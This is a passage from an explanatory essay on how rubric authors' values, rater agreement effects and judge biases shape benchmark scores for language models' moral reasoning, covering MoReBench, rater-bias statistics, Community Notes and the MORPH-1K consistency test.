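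Essay rubrics also carry their authors' values. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers gave AI-written essays higher average totals than students' essays, largely for organisation and formal features. The students matched or beat the AI models on both creativity criteria, so a rubric with more points for creativity could have narrowed or reversed the gap.

The people who write the criteria also tend to have similar backgrounds. Of MoReBench's experts, 83% were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), writing about the benchmark for Scale AI, acknowledge that most were from Western countries and suggest cross-cultural studies. Philosophers from places where doctors usually tell the family the diagnosis first might well write different criteria for the man with terminal cancer.

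### How one weight can change the winner

Suppose an author writes three criteria for that case, and a "tell him" answer and a "respect the family" answer meet them as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | "Tell him" | "Respect the family" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the man has a right to information about his own condition | +3 | yes | no |
| Considers how the family expects him to take the news | +2 | no | yes |
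| Says how the doctor should respond if he asks about his condition | +2 | yes | yes |

The "tell him" answer scores 5/7 (71%), and the "respect the family" answer scores 4/7 (57%). Suppose the author thinks the right to information matters much less when a patient hasn't asked for it, and lowers the first weight from +3 to +1. The "tell him" answer then falls to 3/5 (60%), and the other rises to 4/5 (80%), though the answers and the judge's decisions are the same. Both answers meet the third criterion, so the winner depends on whether the first weight is larger than the second, which is very close to the moral question on which the two answers differ.

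In a full rubric, a single weight has less influence. MoReBench's weights average about 2.25 in size, so a rubric with 23 criteria has about 52 points available. Lowering one weight by two points would change the gap between two answers by at most about four percentage points. But an author who cares more about honesty than about family loyalty is likely to favour honesty in several criteria, and those small differences would add up.

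If a rubric leaves out the weights, the judge has to supply its own. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested judges on pairs of answers where each answer was better on some criteria and the rubric didn't specify how to weigh the criteria against each other. In 29.8% of 400 such cases, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating its trade-off. The tasks were simple ones such as arithmetic and unit conversion, where a judge's values give little reason to favor either answer. On moral questions, the judge's trade-off could easily reflect its values.

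Developers may also deliberately let models set the weights. According to *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), having experts do it is expensive and hard to scale, so many newer methods use a language model instead. This replaces the experts' priorities with the model's.

### Whether the rubrics favour a verdict

MoReBench's rubrics sometimes grade the AI's verdict. The instructions allow rubric writers to specify the right conclusion, mainly when the AI has to act for itself or when all reasonable arguments point the same way. Reviewers of such a rubric are asked to consider whether it also covers the other side.

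Chiu and colleagues tested whether the rubrics favoured one side in 30 dilemmas. Six experts wrote a high-quality argument for a randomly assigned verdict on each dilemma, and five others did the same for the opposite verdict. The first group's arguments averaged 0.53 and the second group's 0.55, a difference well within chance. The researchers concluded that the rubrics did not favour one line of reasoning over another.

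However, this test could hardly have found such a bias. Suppose every rubric gave an extra 0.2 points to one of the two verdicts. Because the researchers assigned the verdicts at random, the first group would have argued for the favoured verdict in about half the cases. The advantages would mostly have cancelled out, leaving the two groups with similar averages even though all 30 rubrics were biased.

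A better test would compare the score gap between the two arguments in each case with the gap between two equally good arguments for the same verdict. If the first gap was usually larger, the verdict would be affecting the rubric scores. Researchers could also group dilemmas by the values in conflict, such as honesty and loyalty, and check whether arguments for the same value usually score higher.

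### A more favourable reading of the same data

Chiu and colleagues concluded that current models' moral reasoning is lacking. Menghang Zhu and the philosopher Seth Lazar dispute this in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, which reanalyses the 500 public dilemmas. When they rescored models' answers against the philosophers' rubrics, the average score was 70.9%. They give three reasons for thinking that this score reflects the test more than the models.

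The philosophers listed everything a good answer might include, while the models wrote one answer. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and had MoReBench's judge check whether each of the philosophers' criteria appeared in them. Rubrics by three leading models captured 83.6 to 89.0% of those criteria by weight. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72%.

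They also found that models raised considerations the philosophers had missed. Across 100 dilemmas and eleven models, they counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human rubric. They had chosen dilemmas where the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content, which should have favoured the philosophers.

The last argument is about how the philosophers wrote the criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe something most good answers would contain, not a step in one particular argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and found that 44% broke it. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the models' average score rose by 18.4 points, to 89.3%.

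Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, adds that nobody knows what a score of 60 or 70% means without a human score to compare it with. The closest comparison is the experts' scores of 0.53 and 0.55 in the 30-case test. If these are fractions of the available credit, the trained philosophers did worse than the models. But the paper's formula gives scores from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 would mean about 76% of the credit, slightly better than the models. The existing human scores therefore don't show whether the philosophers did better or worse than the models.

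### How well the reanalysis holds up

The reanalysis also relies on choices about what to count, and language models made many of the judgments. Its first result depends on how generously the judge matched criteria. Llama 3.2 3B, a small and much older model, captured 81.2% of the human criteria, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Llama 3.1 8B captured more than Gemini, at 86.2%. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have considerable moral knowledge. But any list of twenty or more sensible points might seem to cover most of what a philosopher wrote. A stricter comparison of wording, across all 500 dilemmas, matched only 53.5% of the philosophers' points, though it would miss some that a model had phrased differently. A generic rubric written without seeing the dilemma would be a useful control. If it also captured 80%, the models' scores would be weak evidence of moral knowledge.

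Self-preference could have inflated the count of unique considerations, because GPT-5.4 wrote one of the eleven sets of rubrics and also judged which criteria were unique to each side. Its own rubrics had by far the highest ratio, at 4.44, compared with 2.88 for the next model. Without them, the overall ratio falls only from 2.26 to 2.11. GPT-5.4 also wrote longer rubrics, with about 36 criteria per dilemma compared with the philosophers' 23, which gave it more chances to add something new. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many criteria as the philosophers and still had a ratio of 1.63, so self-preference and length don't seem to explain the whole difference. GPT-5.4's judgments of uniqueness affected all the figures, but their influence was limited because a criterion counted only if it was also unique in a separate comparison of wording.

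The kind of criteria the models added matters more than the number. The largest group of criteria unique to the models, 2,559, concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting concrete steps. The philosophers had 542 of these. For consequences, duties and roles combined, the totals were nearly equal, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' additions may not count as substantive moral considerations. The results are stronger evidence that models write more complete checklists than that they notice more of what is morally at stake.

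The 44% figure is also less firm than it looks. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three judges that Zhu and Lazar compared on a sample of 100 dilemmas. All three agreed in failing only 23.8% of the human criteria, compared with 5.8% of the models' criteria, so the philosophers did break the rule more often. But the philosophers had also been told to make each criterion highly specific to its case, and GPT-5.4's prompt for the check left out this instruction. One criterion it failed asks whether the answer mentions the bad precedent of routinely ignoring a therapist's advice, which is specific to the case but arguably breaks the rule.

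Making a criterion more general usually makes it easier to meet. GPT-5.4 rewrote the criterion about precedent so that an answer can pass by addressing the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating, without mentioning precedent. The average score of three strong models rose from 58.5% on the original criteria to 96.3% on the rewritten ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, passed 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten positive criteria, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did. A test that nearly every model passes can't show which of them reasons well. Zhu and Lazar could check whether the new rubrics still distinguish good reasoning by using them to grade the low-, medium- and high-quality arguments that experts wrote for MoReBench. If the scores no longer separated the three levels, the rewriting would have reduced the test's ability to measure reasoning along with its unfairness.

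The reanalysis still makes the original pessimism hard to defend, because a benchmark score that moves 18 points when the criteria are reworded partly measures the wording. But it doesn't establish the optimistic conclusion either, because each set of rubrics contains a view, not derived from the dilemmas, about how much a good answer should say.

### The same verdict on different grounds

The choice of criteria would matter less if everyone reached a verdict for the same reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* with 500 short moral questions from ETHICS, an older benchmark. Three people answered each question, and for many of the questions they also chose the principles behind their judgment from a fixed list that included harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. Seven language models did the same.

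Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority's verdict 88 to 89% of the time, but often gave different reasons. In one question, a driver says they don't have to pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. The people's answer seems better because the question was whether the excuse cancelled the duty, not whether stealing is wrong.

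Other differences are harder to call mistakes. On questions about everyday wrongdoing, the three leading models cited respect more often than people did, and honesty and promise-keeping less often. A rubric author who thought an act was wrong mainly because it broke a promise would take points off an answer that called it wrong because it was disrespectful.

The people also disagreed with one another. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both parties chose by the number that either chose. If one person picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and justice, the overlap is 1/3. On the everyday questions, average overlap was 0.42 between people and only somewhat lower, at 0.35, between people and models. The leading models overlapped much more with one another, at 0.69, so model-written rubrics might look more consistent simply because models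 tend to choose the same principles.

The study is limited because its five annotators had similar Central European backgrounds and its fixed list of principles, adapted from the philosophers W. D. Ross and Robert Audi, is itself a choice of criteria. But if people who mostly agree on verdicts choose such different principles, two philosophers writing rubrics independently would probably produce noticeably different ones.

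### When rubric authors disagree

MoReBench has one rubric per dilemma, which combines the work of an author and a reviewer. The review catches oversights, especially if the two hold different moral views, but the final rubric doesn't show how far they disagreed. If two experts wrote separate rubrics for even 50 of the dilemmas, comparing the resulting scores would show how much a score depends on who wrote the criteria.

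Averaging can hide such a disagreement. Suppose one author gives the right to information a weight of +3 and another gives it +1. The average is +2, which gives both answers in the earlier example 4/6, or 67%. A reader would conclude they are equally good, though each author thought one was clearly better. If a third author sided with the first, the average would favor the "tell him" answer, just as averaged ratings favor a prior that most raters share.

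Averaging makes more sense when authors differ by accident, for example because one forgot a consideration that both think important. They can usually settle this by talking and adding the missing criterion. But a disagreement about how much honesty matters may remain however long they discuss it.

Reporting the disagreement is more informative in that case. Pan and colleagues suggest naming a winner only if it wins under every weighting the rubric allows. If the authors accept any weight from +1 to +3 for the right to information, neither answer wins, and the report should say so. An answer that met all three criteria would beat both under any of these weights. However, researchers would get fewer rankings, particularly on the divisive questions that interest them most.

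Even if graders agreed on how to weight the criteria, one person's grades wouldn't be a good substitute for another's. Pan and colleagues studied people who had scored pairs of AI answers on several criteria and also picked an overall favourite. The researchers named a winner only when one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Winners based on a person's own scores contradicted that person's overall choice 0.6% of the time, compared with 28.8% for winners based on the average of other people's scores. A single other person's scores did about as badly as the average. The questions weren't specifically moral, but the result suggests that people can accept the same criteria and still apply them very differently.

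Another option is to write separate rubrics for separate moral theories. Chiu and colleagues did this for 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics, which bases duties on principles that everyone could act on, and 64.8% on utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total consequences. They averaged 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on a theory that derives morality from bargaining between self-interested people. The researchers suggest that the first two theories may be more common in academic writing or favoured by training. The rubrics for the other theories could also have been harder to satisfy.

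Separate rubrics make an author's assumptions explicit and suit a researcher testing whether a model can apply a given theory, but they are less suitable for grading ordinary advice. A sensible doctor might consider the man's rights, the likely effects of the news and what a kind person would do, and could score poorly on every rubric that recognises only one of these. Someone also has to choose the theories, and the five used here leave out Confucian ethics and the ethics of care, both of which might give the family's role more weight.

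Ideally, a published comparison of models would report each model's score under several authors' rubrics, and average the scores only if the ranking stays much the same. This is harder in training, because the usual methods need a single reward for each answer. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used MoReBench's criteria as that reward, and the best method raised one model's score from 0.37 to 0.67. In the six dilemmas they plotted, the highest-scoring answers tended to resemble one another more than the highest-scoring solutions to maths problems did. They take this as evidence that training a model to reason about morality doesn't require methods that preserve a variety of answers. But the similarity could come from the rubrics, if each one mainly rewards its author's way of approaching the problem. Repeating the experiment with rubrics from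 authors who disagree would help show which explanation is right.

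## Separating agreement from quality in the ratings

The average rating of a moral answer depends both on how good its reasoning is and on how many evaluators already shared its verdict. Researchers can't separate these influences using the average alone, but they can estimate each one if they choose the answers and raters for that purpose.

### The crossed design

For the terminal diagnosis case, researchers would prepare a strong and a weak answer arguing for telling the man, and a strong and a weak answer arguing for respecting his family's wish. They would ask each rater for a verdict before showing the answers, then have raters on both sides grade all four. This is a *crossed design*, because each level of quality appears with each verdict.

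A simple model of the ratings is

rating = *b* + *q*(strong) + *a*(agrees).

Here *b* is the mark a rater gives to a weak answer whose verdict they reject. A strong argument adds *q* points, and a verdict that matches the rater's prior adds *a* points, which is the agreement effect. Suppose that *b* = 3, *q* = 2 and *a* = 4 on a ten-point scale:

| Answer | Rater who would tell | Rater who would respect the family | Average if 80% would tell | Average if raters are evenly split |
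|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong "tell him" | 9 | 5 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak "tell him" | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Strong "respect the family" | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Weak "respect the family" | 3 | 7 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

All these raters can recognise good reasoning, since each gives the strong version of an argument two points more than the weak version. Yet the lopsided panel rates the weak "tell him" answer (6.2) above the strong "respect the family" answer (5.8). The balanced panel rates the strong answer higher, 7.0 to 5.0.

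To see when the order reverses, let *p* be the share of raters in the majority, here those who would tell. The strong minority answer averages *b* + *q* + *a*(1 − *p*), and the weak majority answer averages *b* + *ap*. The gap between them is

*q* − *a*(2*p* − 1),

which reaches zero when

*p* = (1 + *q*/*a*)/2.

With *q* = 2 and *a* = 4, the reversal point is 0.75, so a panel will prefer the weak answer if more than three quarters of its raters are on that answer's side. If *q* is larger than *a*, the reversal point is above 1 and no panel can reverse the order.

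Experiments on political arguments give a rough idea of realistic values for *a* and *q*. In the replication by Deans-Browne and colleagues, *a* was 1.95 points across the whole belief scale and *q* was 1.45, which puts the reversal point at 87%. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* reports 1.2 and 0.68, which puts it at 78%. Hedrih reports that the original ratio was roughly three to one, which puts it at two thirds. Only 11% of clinicians in the Jeddah survey sided with the family, so a panel of clinicians could easily be past all three points.

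However, these values of *a* span the whole belief scale. If every rater were only one step from neutral, *a* would be about 0.65 by the replication's figures, well below *q*, and even a unanimous panel would rank the strong answer first. The ranking therefore depends on how firmly the raters hold their views as well as how many are on each side.

### Estimating the agreement effect

In practice researchers have to estimate *a*, which requires raters from both sides. Suppose the "tell him" answers are better argued than the "respect the family" answers by *d* points. Raters who would tell will then score them *a* + *d* points higher, and the other raters will score them *d* − *a* points higher. Half the difference between these two figures is *a*, and half their sum is *d*.

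For example, if the first group prefers the "tell him" answers by 5 points and the second group prefers the "respect the family" answers by 3, the agreement effect is (5 + 3)/2 = 4, and the "tell him" arguments are better by (5 − 3)/2 = 1. A researcher with only the first group would see a 5-point preference and couldn't tell how much of it came from agreement and how much from quality.

The model assumes that agreement adds the same amount to the ratings of strong and weak arguments, as it seemed to in the political experiments. It also treats a prior as a yes or no and gives everyone the same *a*. Researchers can relax that assumption by recording how strongly each rater holds their view.

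A third assumption is that points on the scale are equally spaced and that the scale is wide enough for raters to give the scores they want. In the example, a strong answer with a welcome verdict already gets 9 out of 10. If raters started from a higher *b*, the best answers would cluster at 10, and quality would seem to matter less when raters agreed with the verdict.

The hardest requirement is to know which arguments are strong without relying on someone's moral views. Researchers can reduce this problem by deliberately weakening a good argument. In a 2016 study of scientific explanations, Emily Hopkins, Deena Weisberg and Jordan Taylor made bad explanations by replacing the key information with circular or empty statements. Researchers could do the same to arguments on both sides of a moral question. For instance, they could replace an answer's point about what the man has said he wants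 to know with a sentence repeating that honesty matters. Raters on either side could accept that the weakened version is worse.

When researchers can't build the arguments themselves, they can use expert ratings as the measure of quality. Keith Stanovich and Richard West did this in 1997 with arguments on 23 topics. They used regression to estimate how well the experts' ratings and people's own beliefs each predicted people's ratings of the arguments. Both were independent predictors. People whose ratings matched the experts' more closely were also less influenced by their own beliefs. But if the experts mostly share a moral view, their tendency to favor arguments they agree with becomes part of the standard, and raters who share that view will seem better at judging quality.

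### The same test for model judges

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether model judges grade arguments by their conclusions. In one experiment, the judges graded well-written essays about misinformation and harmful stereotypes, with identical structures but opposite conclusions. The conclusion's effect on the score varied widely between models. Gemma-2-9b scored an essay 3.40 points lower when the essay supported a harmful stereotype, GPT-4o-mini 2.76 points lower, and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.24 points lower.

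A judge might reasonably suspect that an essay defending a false stereotype has something wrong with it. To rule this out, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, so that there would be no true facts about him to influence the ratings. They then trained copies of a small model on documents that either praised or criticised him. Training on praise raised the model's persuasiveness rating of the bare statement "Soriel Anvik is honest" from 1 to 6 out of 7, and cut its rating of some strong arguments against him from 7 to 1. Training on criticism had the opposite effect. These are extreme examples, and the average shifts were mostly between 1 and 2 points.

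The experiment shows that changing what a model believes can change how it grades. The model's belief is defensible, since a thousand documents praising someone are some evidence that he is honest, but they don't make a one-sentence assertion persuasive. When the researchers tested other bare assertions, they told judges to assess the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed with it, but this didn't remove the bias. Judges who explained an inflated score usually acknowledged that the statement lacked evidence, then gave it a high mark for being generally accepted.

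Most of the judges that Zahraei and colleagues name are small or older models, and the study used mainly factual claims. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller when newer models judge moral dilemmas.

### Lenient raters and poor judges of arguments

A rater who gives high marks to arguments they agree with might be applying a lower standard to them, or might be worse at noticing which ones are weak. *Signal detection theory*, a framework for studying how people pick out a faint signal from noise, can distinguish between these possibilities.

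Raters sort arguments into acceptable and flawed. The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of strong arguments they accept, and the *false alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of weak arguments they accept. Let *z* convert a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.8) = 0.84. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

measures the ability to tell strong from weak, and

*C* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2

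measures strictness, with lower values meaning more leniency. Here is how the two explanations would look for one rater:

| Arguments | Strong ones accepted | Weak ones accepted | *d*′ | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater disagrees | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Rater agrees and is only more lenient | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Rater agrees and judges less well | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

Leniency is much easier to correct than a failure to notice flaws. A lenient rater still ranks the arguments for each verdict properly, and a balanced panel can cancel the advantage that one side gets. But if raters stop noticing flaws in arguments they agree with, balancing the panel can't recover that information.

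Wolfe and Kurby (2016) used a crossed design of this kind in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*. They recruited 40 students with firm views on whether spanking is effective discipline and whether television violence causes real violence. The students judged 40 one-sentence arguments, half of them sound. The unsound arguments gave reasons irrelevant to their claims, as in the argument that television violence causes real violence because children often comment on violent shows while watching them.

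Students were more lenient towards arguments for their own side on both topics, but no worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. A second experiment with 118 students gave similar results, and students with neutral views did no better than the others at spotting unsound arguments. Recruiting neutral raters might therefore remove a source of leniency without improving how well unsound arguments are spotted.

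Students who were better at spotting unsound arguments were just as lenient towards their own side in the first experiment, and were less lenient in only one of four comparisons in the second. Stanovich and West's finding was more encouraging, so it is unclear whether choosing skilled raters reduces the agreement effect.

The unsound arguments in these experiments were also easy to fault in principle, because the reasons they gave were irrelevant. A weak moral answer may give relevant reasons but weigh them badly. Raters who like the conclusion could find bad weighing harder to detect than an irrelevant reason, but the experiments don't test this.

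Deans-Browne and Singmann applied signal detection to everyday political arguments and unexpectedly found that people's ability to tell good arguments from bad increased with the strength of their beliefs. In studies of formal logic, people are sometimes worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion is believable. But a linear model of the data on political arguments, much like the one with *b*, *q* and *a*, did not show this increase.

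The conflict could come from the measurements. Signal detection needs yes-or-no judgments, so the researchers split a six-point scale in half. Its *z* conversion also stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If moderate believers accept 60% of good arguments and 40% of bad ones, *d*′ is 0.51. If strong believers accept 95% and 75%, the gap is still 20 percentage points, but *d*′ is 0.97. The strong believers then appear to judge better under signal detection, but no differently under the other method. Deans-Browne and Singmann suspect that the methods' different assumptions explain the result, so it would be premature to prefer raters with strong opinions.

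Signal detection also needs many judgments from each rater. In Wolfe and Kurby's experiments, each student's hit rate for one side of one topic was based on only five arguments. Collecting more judgments is manageable when each argument is a single sentence, but few raters would carefully read dozens of chatbot answers to similar dilemmas. The reason for a rater's leniency also can't be inferred from a lower *C*. The rater may have knowingly lowered the standard, or every argument for that side may have seemed stronger.

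### Strict raters and selectively strict ones

Some raters mark everything lower than others do. If a strict rater happens to grade most of the "respect the family" answers, those answers will look worse for reasons unrelated to their verdict. *Many-facet Rasch models*, which researchers in educational testing use to compare examiners, correct for this by estimating each rater's severity along with the quality of each answer.

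*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits such a model to ratings of text summaries, separately for people and for model judges. The chance that a rater gives the mark *c* + 1 instead of *c* depends on four things:

log [*P*(*c* + 1)/*P*(*c*)] = *θ* − *ρ* − *δ* − *τ*.

*θ* is the quality of the text, *ρ* is the severity of the rater, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on the dimension being graded, and *τ* is how hard it is to get from mark *c* to the next one. The model estimates *τ* separately for each step, so the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 4 to 5.

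Suppose a moral answer has *θ* = 1, and both *δ* and *τ* are 0. Choosing between two neighbouring marks, a rater with a severity of 0 will give the higher one about 73% of the time (odds of *e*¹ to 1), and a rater with a severity of 1 will give it 50% of the time. The model can allow for this difference even if the two raters graded mostly different answers, as long as enough answers share raters to put everyone on the same scale.

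The basic model doesn't detect the agreement effect because it gives each rater a single severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that this is unrealistic when raters are biased towards some of the people or things they rate. A rater who is one unit too harsh on "respect the family" answers and one unit too generous to "tell him" answers would have an average severity of 0 and look fair. But if one answer of each kind had a quality of 1, the rater would choose the higher mark 88% of the time for the "tell him" answer and 50% of the time for the "respect the family" answer.

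Researchers can fix this by adding a term *β* for each combination of rater and type of content. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did so with nine language models rating how hateful online comments were. They tested whether each model was stricter or more lenient depending on which of 14 identity groups a comment was about. Of the 126 combinations, 82 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models, for example, more readily rated comments about Muslims as hateful. Replacing the identity groups with verdicts would test the agreement effect in moral grading.

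The study also shows a risk in relying on agreement. The models agreed closely with one another on some of the most serious questions, such as whether a comment called for violence. But the steps of the scale for these questions came out in the wrong order, so a higher answer didn't reliably indicate a more hateful comment.

Sachdeva and Boudol measured the models' severity by fixing each comment's hatefulness at the value estimated from human ratings. A model's bias was therefore its departure from the human raters. This is a sensible way to compare models with people, but any view the raters shared became part of the scale.

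### Estimating viewpoints from the ratings alone

Rasch models with a *β* term require researchers to decide in advance which types of content might divide the raters, but the method behind Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does not. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The system publishes notes that people who usually disagree rate as helpful.

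Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, predict the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

*r̂* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

The first term, *μ*, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, so it is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates all these numbers from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics.

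The model with *b*, *q* and *a* has the same structure. Suppose raters who would tell are at +1 and the others at −1, while "tell him" answers are at +2 and "respect the family" answers at −2. If *μ* is 5, *i*ₙ is 2 for strong answers and 0 for weak ones, and leniency is left out, a rater who would tell gives a weak "tell him" answer 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 and a strong "respect the family" answer 5 + 2 − 2 = 5, as in the first table. Ranking the answers by *i*ₙ puts both strong answers above both weak ones, even if 80% of the raters would tell.

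Real ratings are noisier, and a note popular with one large group could still get a high *i*ₙ. Wojcik and colleagues discourage this by penalising large values of *i*ₙ five times as heavily as large values of the viewpoint terms. Viewpoints therefore account for as much of the ratings as possible, and only the support they can't explain goes into *i*ₙ. The system labels a note helpful only if its *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

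Surveys of Twitter users suggest that the method works. People who saw notes it chose were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by a simple supermajority vote reduced agreement by 22%. Democrats also found the method's notes more helpful than the baselines' notes, by about 3 percentage points, and Republicans by about 10. These comparisons may overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers used the same survey to choose among algorithms. In a later survey, notes that the method scored highly reduced agreement by about 26%.

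The highest-scoring notes on Community Notes tend to be ones that hardly divide raters. But these notes correct facts, and a moral answer that appeals to both sides isn't necessarily better reasoned. It may just avoid saying anything that either side would dislike. The same method could therefore reward a moral answer that lists considerations on both sides over one that argues carefully for a conclusion.

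The original version also discarded raters whose early ratings matched the system's provisional labels less than 66% of the time. Together, this filter and a check on the raters' own notes removed about half of the raters. The filter makes sense for keeping out careless or malicious users, but in a moral panel it could also remove careful, honest raters who hold unusual views.

A single scale of viewpoints can also miss some disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found two scales, one for left and right and another that they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided people most on it.

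This result shows that raters who are balanced on one question can be divided on another. A panel split evenly over telling the patient might still lean heavily towards trusting doctors, and a one-scale model could treat that leaning as part of an answer's quality. The result doesn't prove that the system wrongly rejected good notes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the divisive notes had low helpfulness scores even with two scales, and some may have been less helpful.

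The method also needs a lot of data. Wojcik and colleagues kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters who had given at least ten, which left 3,261 raters. With only eight to twelve raters per comparison, as in *Discerning What Matters*, one or two of them could determine whether an answer seemed to appeal to both sides. For a study of that size, asking raters directly for their verdicts would be cheaper and more reliable.

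### When all the raters share a value

None of these methods can detect a value that all the raters share. If everyone on the panel would tell the man, the four answers in the first table get 9, 7, 5 and 3. Those ratings fit perfectly with either an agreement effect of 4 points or "tell him" arguments that really are 4 points better.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes viewpoints in the Community Notes model as whatever best explains the variation in how people vote. A preference that everyone shares causes no variation, so it goes into *i*ₙ. In a Rasch model it goes into *θ*, and in signal detection it can enter through the experts who decide which arguments are strong. A panel that is evenly split over the verdict can also share a value. For example, raters on both sides of the terminal diagnosis case might care only about the man's welfare and mark down any answer that considers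 what the family will have to live with afterwards.

### MORPH-1K

Researchers can change a case in a way that shouldn't matter morally and check whether the model's answer stays the same. This avoids some of these problems because nobody has to rate quality. Kilov and colleagues used this approach to test moral sensitivity without a model judge.

Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4. To cover a wide range, the researchers combined themes from moral foundations theory with four settings: personal relationships, work, institutions and relations with outsiders. They then added three kinds of distraction:

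- **Emotional stories.** A short, unrelated narrative with a positive, neutral or negative tone came before the case.
- **Irrelevant details.** GPT-5.4 added details to the case, including some that might matter morally in other circumstances. Two experts checked a sample of 30 and almost completely agreed that the additions were irrelevant.
- **Chat history.** The case came after an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot.

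Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the distractions. Each model answered three times, and the researchers pooled the lists.

To compare two lists, they used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

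similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The researchers matched each feature in one list to the most similar feature in the other, then averaged the similarity scores. They did this in both directions because the distractions could make a model either add features or leave them out.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. For a baseline, the researchers also compared each model's lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases. The baseline was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, and every model scored at least 0.16 above its own baseline under every kind of distraction.

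The floor is essential because the same score can mean different things with different embedding models. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the texts of moral scenarios using another embedding model. Unrelated scenarios scored 0.27 on average, and lightly edited versions of the same scenario scored 0.90. A score of 0.6 would suggest a fairly close match there, but in MORPH-1K unrelated cases score about that much.

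Kilov and colleagues conclude that the models kept identifying substantially the same features. This result is more optimistic than that of *Discerning What Matters*, where irrelevant details seemed to hurt the models' performance. But people in that earlier study judged how well an answer had identified the relevant features, while MORPH-1K measures whether the identified features changed.

The distractions did change how many features most models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models mainly divided up the same content differently, but accept that the similarity score may have been too coarse to detect real changes. As a check, they tested a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and some of its scores fell to the floor or below. The method can therefore detect large failures, but it may still miss small ones.

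A small drop in the average score could reflect an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the terminal diagnosis case, but after a distraction it leaves out whether the man has said he wants to know. If the other nine features still match at 0.90 and the missing one's closest match scores 0.60, the average falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. The model would still score far above its floor despite omitting perhaps the most important consideration.

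It would also help to know how similar a model's lists are when it answers the same unaltered case again. A score of 0.83 would mean that the distractions had changed something if repeated answers scored 0.95, but almost nothing if they scored 0.84.

### Why consistency is not enough

The evaluator's values still affect these tests, because someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses changes such as the weather or the time of day, and forbids any that affect relationships, intentions or outcomes. People on both sides of the terminal diagnosis case can agree that the weather doesn't matter, but they might disagree about whether the man's religion or number of children does. These tests avoid the agreement effect best when they use only trivial changes, but such changes are also the least likely to expose a subtle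 weakness.

If trivial changes alter a model's moral judgment, something is wrong with its reasoning, but a model whose judgments stay consistent may still reason poorly. Kilov and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, since a model could give the same generic list every time, such as "honesty, autonomy, avoiding harm", which would suit almost any medical case. Comparing each model's consistency with its own floor, the score it gets across unrelated cases, partly guards against this, because a model that always gave the same list would score just as highly on both. The gaps between the two scores in MORPH-1K suggest that the models' lists were specific to the cases, but not that they contained the right features.

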